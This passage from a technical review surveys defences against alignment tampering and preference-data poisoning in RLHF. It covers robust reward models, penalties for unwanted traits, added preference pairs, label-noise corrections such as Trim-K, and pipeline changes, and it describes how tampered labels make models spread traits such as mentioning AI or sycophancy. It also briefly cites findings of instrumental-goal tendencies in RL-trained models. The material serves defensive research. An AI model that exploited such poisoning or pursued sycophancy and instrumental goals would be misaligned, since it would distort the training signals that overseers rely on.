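RRM adds training pairs in which the chosen answer to one prompt becomes the losing answer to an unrelated prompt. Even a poor answer to the second prompt beats it by being on topic. If a trait wins regardless of the prompt, these extra pairs should cancel some of its advantage. They did so in the tampered data, where the share of pairs with the keyword only in the chosen answer fell from 41.21 to 10.32 per cent, and the share with it only in the rejected answer rose from 0.12 to 4.11 per cent. A reward model based only on the keyword would now give it a bonus of about 0.9 points, compared with 5.8 before.

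The table shows how each reward model scored the keyword and what happened under PPO. The gap is the difference, in standard deviations, between the average scores of the policy's answers with and without the keyword.

| Reward model | Matched pairs won by the keyword | Gap on the policy's own answers | Highest bias rate | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoRM | 87.0% | 2.3 | 59% | 64% |
| WARM | 96.8% | 2.2 | 100% | over 90% |
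| RRM | 62.6% | 2.1 | 67% | 70% |

The standard reward model favoured the keyword in 76.9 per cent of matched pairs, so InfoRM and WARM made that preference more consistent. Only RRM weakened it.

InfoRM and RRM raised the bias rate less than WARM did, but they also raised the win rate less (see the two right-hand columns), so they may simply have slowed training down. The starting policy had a bias rate of about 19 per cent, and a win rate of 50 per cent means no improvement on it. With InfoRM, the bias rate rose by 40 points and the win rate by 14. With RRM the rises were 48 and 20 points, and with WARM they were 81 and over 40. InfoRM and RRM therefore added more bias for each point of win rate than WARM did, although the comparison is rough because a bias rate can't go above 100 per cent.

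Best-of-N sampling gave a similar result, with the bias rate and win rate rising almost identically for all three reward models. This happened because each model scored the policy's biased answers about two standard deviations above the unbiased ones, a gap similar to that of the external reward models that penalized the keyword. A more robust reward model can remove the bonus for the trait itself, but the policy's biased answers will still score higher if they are better in other ways.

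### Repeated rounds of RLHF

Developers often collect new comparisons from a tuned policy and retrain the reward model on them, because the reward model will have to score answers like these next. Hahm and colleagues did this for five rounds. After each round, the best-performing version of the policy generated four answers to each of 2,560 new prompts, and GPT-4.1 ranked them. They added the new pairs to the old ones, trained a new reward model, and restarted tuning from the original tampering policy.

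| Round | Keyword only in chosen answer | In both | In neither | Only in rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.21% | 3.12% | 55.55% | 0.12% |
| 2 | 28.52% | 34.38% | 37.03% | 0.08% |
| 3 | 22.48% | 49.69% | 27.77% | 0.06% |
| 4 | 18.32% | 59.41% | 22.22% | 0.06% |
| 5 | 16.88% | 64.52% | 18.56% | 0.04% |

The bias rate rose about as fast in the second and third rounds as in the first. It rose more slowly in the fourth and far more slowly in the fifth, but the win rate also improved more slowly in the fifth.

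Hahm and colleagues attribute the slowdown to a fall in the share of pairs with the keyword only in the chosen answer. The share fell only because the dataset grew. If each round added one pair per new prompt, it went from 5,120 pairs to 15,360, while the number of pairs with the keyword only in the chosen answer rose from about 2,110 to about 2,590. The number with the keyword only in the rejected answer stayed at about six. In the fifth round, the answer with the keyword was still chosen in more than 99 per cent of pairs where only one answer contained it.

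Nearly all the new pairs had the keyword in both answers, because the best-performing model mentioned AI almost every time. Those pairs can teach a reward model to tell a good answer from a slightly worse one, which may have made it rely less on the keyword. But they contain no evidence against the keyword, which would require pairs of good answers where only one mentions AI. GPT-4.1 usually preferred the answer without the keyword in that kind of pair, so its labels would probably have corrected the bias if the policy had generated such pairs.

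### Whether quality has to suffer

Hahm and colleagues attribute the trade-off between bias and quality to the strong correlation between the two, but they created that correlation by never training the policy on a good answer without the keyword. Suppressing the keyword therefore also suppressed most of the policy's good answers. Avoiding mentions of AI does not generally conflict with being helpful, since all four external reward models scored GPT-4.1-mini's keyword-free answers above the policy's biased ones.

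The theory of the ideally tuned policy gives some idea of what avoiding the trait should cost. Suppose that good answers without the trait make up a share $q$ of the starting policy's answers to a prompt. A policy that wrote only those answers would have a KL divergence from the starting policy of

$$\ln(1/q)$$

If $q$ is 1 per cent, the divergence is 4.6. The KL penalty is then 0.46 points of reward with β = 0.1, and less than 0.005 points with the β of 0.001 used for PPO. Both are far smaller than the 8.5-point gap between the tampering policy's two kinds of answer, so the penalty would not have prevented PPO from reaching good keyword-free answers. Finding them is harder, because PPO can reinforce only what the policy writes, and biased answers were available to reinforce from the first step.

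To test how much of the trade-off is inherent, researchers could train the tampering policy on a few good answers without the keyword and then repeat the trials. If the bias stopped growing with little loss in win rate, the problem would have been a shortage of good alternatives. I expect a milder trade-off in ordinary chatbots, because they can usually write a good answer without flattery or a bulleted list, but these trials don't measure that.

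### Penalising a known trait

A developer who knows which trait to look for can subtract points from every answer that has it. Shapira and colleagues work out how large the penalty needs to be. They consider only policies whose trait rate is no higher than the starting policy's, and among those they look for the one closest to $\pi^*$, the policy that ordinary RLHF aims for:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) \quad\text{such that}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g] \le \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[g]$$

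As before, $g$ is 1 for an answer with the trait and 0 otherwise. Handling the constraint with a Lagrange multiplier gives a policy of the form

$$\pi(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{\,(r(y) - \lambda g(y))/\beta}$$

which is what RLHF would produce if every answer with the trait lost $\lambda$ points. Tuning multiplies the odds of the trait by $m_1/m_0$, the ratio of exponential moments from the covariance theorem, and the penalty divides them by $e^{\lambda/\beta}$. The two cancel when

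$$\lambda = \max\Big\{0,\; \beta \ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\Big\}$$

This penalty holds the trait's rate exactly where it started if tuning would have raised it, and is zero otherwise. It doesn't affect how tuning changes the balance between answers within each group, so among answers without the trait, tuning still favours the better ones as much as it would without the penalty.

The guarantee stops a trait from spreading but doesn't reduce it, so a model that starts out sycophantic stays that way. A separate penalty for each prompt would take a lot of computation and might not carry over to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also derive a single penalty for all prompts, but it controls only the average rate, so the trait can grow on some prompts while it shrinks on others. The penalty also needs a reliable detector. Keywords are easy to count, but agreement through selective framing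 is harder to detect, and optimisation will tend to produce whatever forms of agreement the detector misses.

Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman, who subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward and reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. Neither group tested such a penalty on a policy whose better answers carry the trait. In theory, the penalty would hold the tampering policy's bias rate at 19.4 per cent and move the remaining answers towards the best available ones without the keyword, though those would still be hard to find.

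A penalty can also replace one fault with another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tuned a small Llama model with GRPO and deducted 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens in an answer, with four runs per setting. The answers became shorter but also more confident in tone, and the model got fewer open-ended trivia questions right, while its score on a multiple-choice test didn't change. Without the length penalty, confidence and accuracy didn't change, so the penalty caused the shift. One plausible reason for the more confident tone is that the model shortened its answers by leaving out caveats.

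Lamparth and colleagues also prove that tests on a fixed set of answers can't distinguish a successful correction from one that has moved the problem elsewhere or gone too far, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer in the set. The tuned policy will produce different answers, and the damage may appear only in those. They recommend optimising at least two starting policies against the corrected reward, then checking length, confidence and sycophancy as well as accuracy. None of 30 published works on such corrections reported enough evidence to show that the correction had succeeded. The guarantee for the agreement penalty covers only one trait, so it doesn't rule out the problem moving elsewhere either.

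### Adding pairs in which the trait loses

A developer can add preference pairs in which the answer with the trait is rejected, instead of changing the reward by hand. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither answer had a given bias and asked GPT-4o to rewrite the rejected answer to include it. They kept the original chosen answer as the preferred one. They then fine-tuned reward models on these pairs and some ordinary ones from Chatbot Arena.

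Averaged over five biases, the reward models' disagreement with the majority of human judges fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent. The gap between how often the models and people preferred the biased version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench barely changed, so there was little sign that quality had dropped.

Disagreement fell on average, but not for every bias. It fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6 to 17.3 per cent for structure and from 40.6 to 44.4 per cent for sycophancy. The original reward models had favoured structured answers about as often as people did, and sycophantic ones less often, so the extra pairs overcorrected them. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not use the corrected reward models to tune a policy, the step that Lamparth and colleagues consider essential.

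Another option is to add ties, pairs of equally good answers, which Moya and colleagues use to weaken a model's reliance on irrelevant features. If the two answers differ in the trait, a tie pulls the trait's bonus towards zero, but less strongly than a loss does. For a reward model that scores answers only by whether they contain the keyword, about 1,400 added losses or 8,400 added ties would bring the keyword's share of wins in the tampered data down to 60 per cent.

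Either kind of pair could remove the reward model's bonus for the keyword, but the model would then only match the external reward models, which amplified the keyword anyway. To stop the tampering policy, the added pairs would have to teach the reward model to penalise the keyword by about as much as the difference in quality.

*BA-DPO* (2026) has a related limit. It estimates how much annotators favour a declared attribute, such as length or Markdown styling, and removes that shared bias from training. But GPT-4.1 was mildly biased against the keyword, so an accurate correction would have favoured the keyword.

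### Preserving the reasons behind preferences

*Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes a method meant to prevent a model from drifting towards a few popular traits over repeated rounds of training. GPT-4o first labels the likely reasons annotators preferred each chosen answer, using a list of 25 features in five groups (style, tone, harmlessness, background knowledge and informativeness). A classifier learns to predict suitable features for new prompts, and its predictions are adjusted so that the overall mix of features matches the original human data. GPT-4o then turns the features into system prompts, which guide the model being trained when it writes and compares new answers.

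They tested this on a version of Mistral 7B, with 10,000 labelled pairs and four further rounds of 5,000 prompts. The win rates below are against GPT-4 and are adjusted for length. MT-Bench is a test scored from 0 to 10.

| Method | Win rate | Average length (characters) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated DPO with a separate reward model | 13.13% | 1,709 | 6.53 |
| The same, with a length penalty | 12.19% | 1,689 | 6.60 |
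| Repeated DPO with the model as its own judge | 14.23% | 2,412 | 6.56 |
| Preserved features | 15.24% | 1,187 | 6.88 |

Although the method does not target length, it kept answers short without reducing their quality. On another test, its accuracy at recognising harmless answers rose from 0.47 to 0.73 over the rounds, while accuracy fell for both kinds of repeated DPO. The method's main drawback was its additional use of GPT-4o.

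The method's weakness is its fixed list of features, which Kim and colleagues acknowledge can't cover every bias. Their list doesn't include "mentions AI". Given the tampered pairs, GPT-4o would probably name accuracy or harmlessness as the reason for each choice. Those reasons would be correct, but the model being trained would still learn to write accurate, harmless answers that mention AI.

### Defences against wrong labels

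Other methods assume that some of the labels are false. Yang and colleagues, who also studied how many reversed labels an attacker needs, designed two versions of DPO for this case in October 2026. In their simplified model, the effect of reversing a label depends only on how much the two answers' features differ, so a developer can calculate each pair's potential damage before training, without knowing which labels are false. Trim-K discards the $K$ pairs that could do the most damage, while Soft-Trim-K gives them less weight.

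If an attacker reverses at most $K$ of $N$ labels, the gradient under Trim-K differs from the honest one by at most

$$b + \frac{K\,\delta}{N-K}$$

where $\delta$ is the largest potential damage from any pair that remains, and $b$ is the error from throwing away honest data. The guarantee fails if the developer sets $K$ below the true number of reversals. Setting it too high discards more good data.

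The tests used 160,000 pairs from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, with 30 per cent of the labels reversed, and measured how far the resulting policy was from one trained on honest labels. When the attack hit the most dangerous pairs, the distance was 0.155 for ordinary DPO, 0.064 for Soft-Trim-K and 0.018 for Trim-K. Trim-K helped much less against an attack with a specific target, reducing the distance from 0.130 to 0.118 when the same extra penalty on large changes was applied with and without it.

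An attack on 30 per cent of the labels is a severe test, as Yang and colleagues say. The poisoning experiments described earlier used 0.5 to 10 per cent. With smaller attacks, the loss of honest data could outweigh the protection. The guarantees cover only models with fixed features, although the team ran preliminary tests on small nonlinear models.

Earlier noise-tolerant methods assume that labels are wrong at random. If a share $\eta$ of them is reversed, a standard correction replaces the loss on each pair with

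$$\frac{(1-\eta)\,\ell(y_w, y_l) - \eta\,\ell(y_l, y_w)}{1-2\eta}$$

where $\ell(y_w,y_l)$ is the usual loss when $y_w$ is the chosen answer and $\ell(y_l,y_w)$ is the loss with the labels swapped. On average, the errors cancel and the loss equals the one that honest labels would give. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) develops corrections for random reversals in both RLHF and DPO.

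Neither approach fits alignment tampering, because the labels are correct. The correction does nothing with $\eta = 0$ and strengthens the bias with a larger $\eta$. The labels from Hahm and colleagues' human survey would give the keyword a bonus of 3.3 points in a reward model whose only input was the keyword. Assuming that 3 per cent of the labels were mistakes would raise the bonus to 5.2, because the correction treats the few pairs that count against the keyword as probable errors.

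Trim-K might remove some tampered pairs by accident, since a good answer that mentions AI is very different from a harmful one that doesn't. But even if it discarded 30 per cent of the dataset and every discarded pair had the keyword only in the chosen answer, such pairs would still make up 16 per cent of the remaining data. In Hahm and colleagues' mixing experiment, 5 per cent was enough to amplify the bias.

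### Changes to the pipeline

The remaining options change where the answers, labels or rewards come from. Most have no direct test against alignment tampering.

| Change | Status |
|---|---|
| Close the quality gap before tuning | tested as a control, and the bias did not grow |
| Use a reward model trained on other data | tested, and the bias still grew |
| Compare answers from several independent models | proposal only |
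| Record the reasons for each label | proposal only |
| Use automatically checkable rewards | proposal only |
| Remove the faulty reward and filter the data | used by OpenAI, without a controlled test |

Of the changes in the table, only closing the quality gap stopped amplification. Hahm and colleagues closed it by building a new policy whose two kinds of answer were equally good, but a developer can't do this to a finished model. A practical version might be to find a trait that accompanies good answers, rewrite some of those answers without it, and fine-tune the model on them before collecting preferences.

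Adding answers from other models would target the same correlation in the preference data. If every comparison included a good answer without the keyword, answers with the keyword would lose many of the comparisons they now win. DPO could also teach the policy to write good answers without the keyword directly, because it trains on the text of the chosen answers, while under PPO the policy would still have to discover that style. But a reward model trained on other models' writing may score the policy's own answers less accurately, and different models can share a correlation, as the sycophancy in OLMo 3's preference data showed.

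If labellers recorded the reasons for their preferences, a reward model could score quality and the unwanted trait separately. Collecting such labels is feasible, since OpenAI's contractors ticked boxes for particular faults in 2022. Lowering the score slightly for the trait would not be enough, as the results with external reward models showed. A developer would have to give the labellers' objections to the trait more weight than the difference in quality, which amounts to the penalty discussed above.

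Some tasks need no preference labels because a program can check the answer, though no program can check whether advice is kind or an essay is interesting. Using such checks protects against preference poisoning, except, according to Sanderson and colleagues, in decentralised training, where untrusted computers supply some of the answers. Alignment tampering can still occur, because the covariance theorem holds for any reward. If a model's correct solutions mention a brand more often than its wrong ones, rewarding correctness will also make mentions of the brand more common. Hahm and colleagues cite *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), which found stronger tendencies towards instrumental goals in models trained by reinforcement learning, such as DeepSeek-R1, but that comparison doesn't establish whether a correlation with success was the cause.

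OpenAI removed the reward behind the goblin habit and filtered its training data, but its account doesn't include results from a model trained after both changes. The account does show a drop in goblin mentions in GPT-5.4, but that came after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality.

Filtering did not stop lists from becoming more common in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, and it might not stop the keyword either. Dropping every pair that contained the keyword would leave about 56 per cent of the tampered dataset. The remaining pairs would not train a reward model to favour the keyword, but they would still train it to prefer safe answers to harmful ones, and the policy's safe answers mention AI. The result is harder to predict with DPO, because every chosen answer would lack the keyword.
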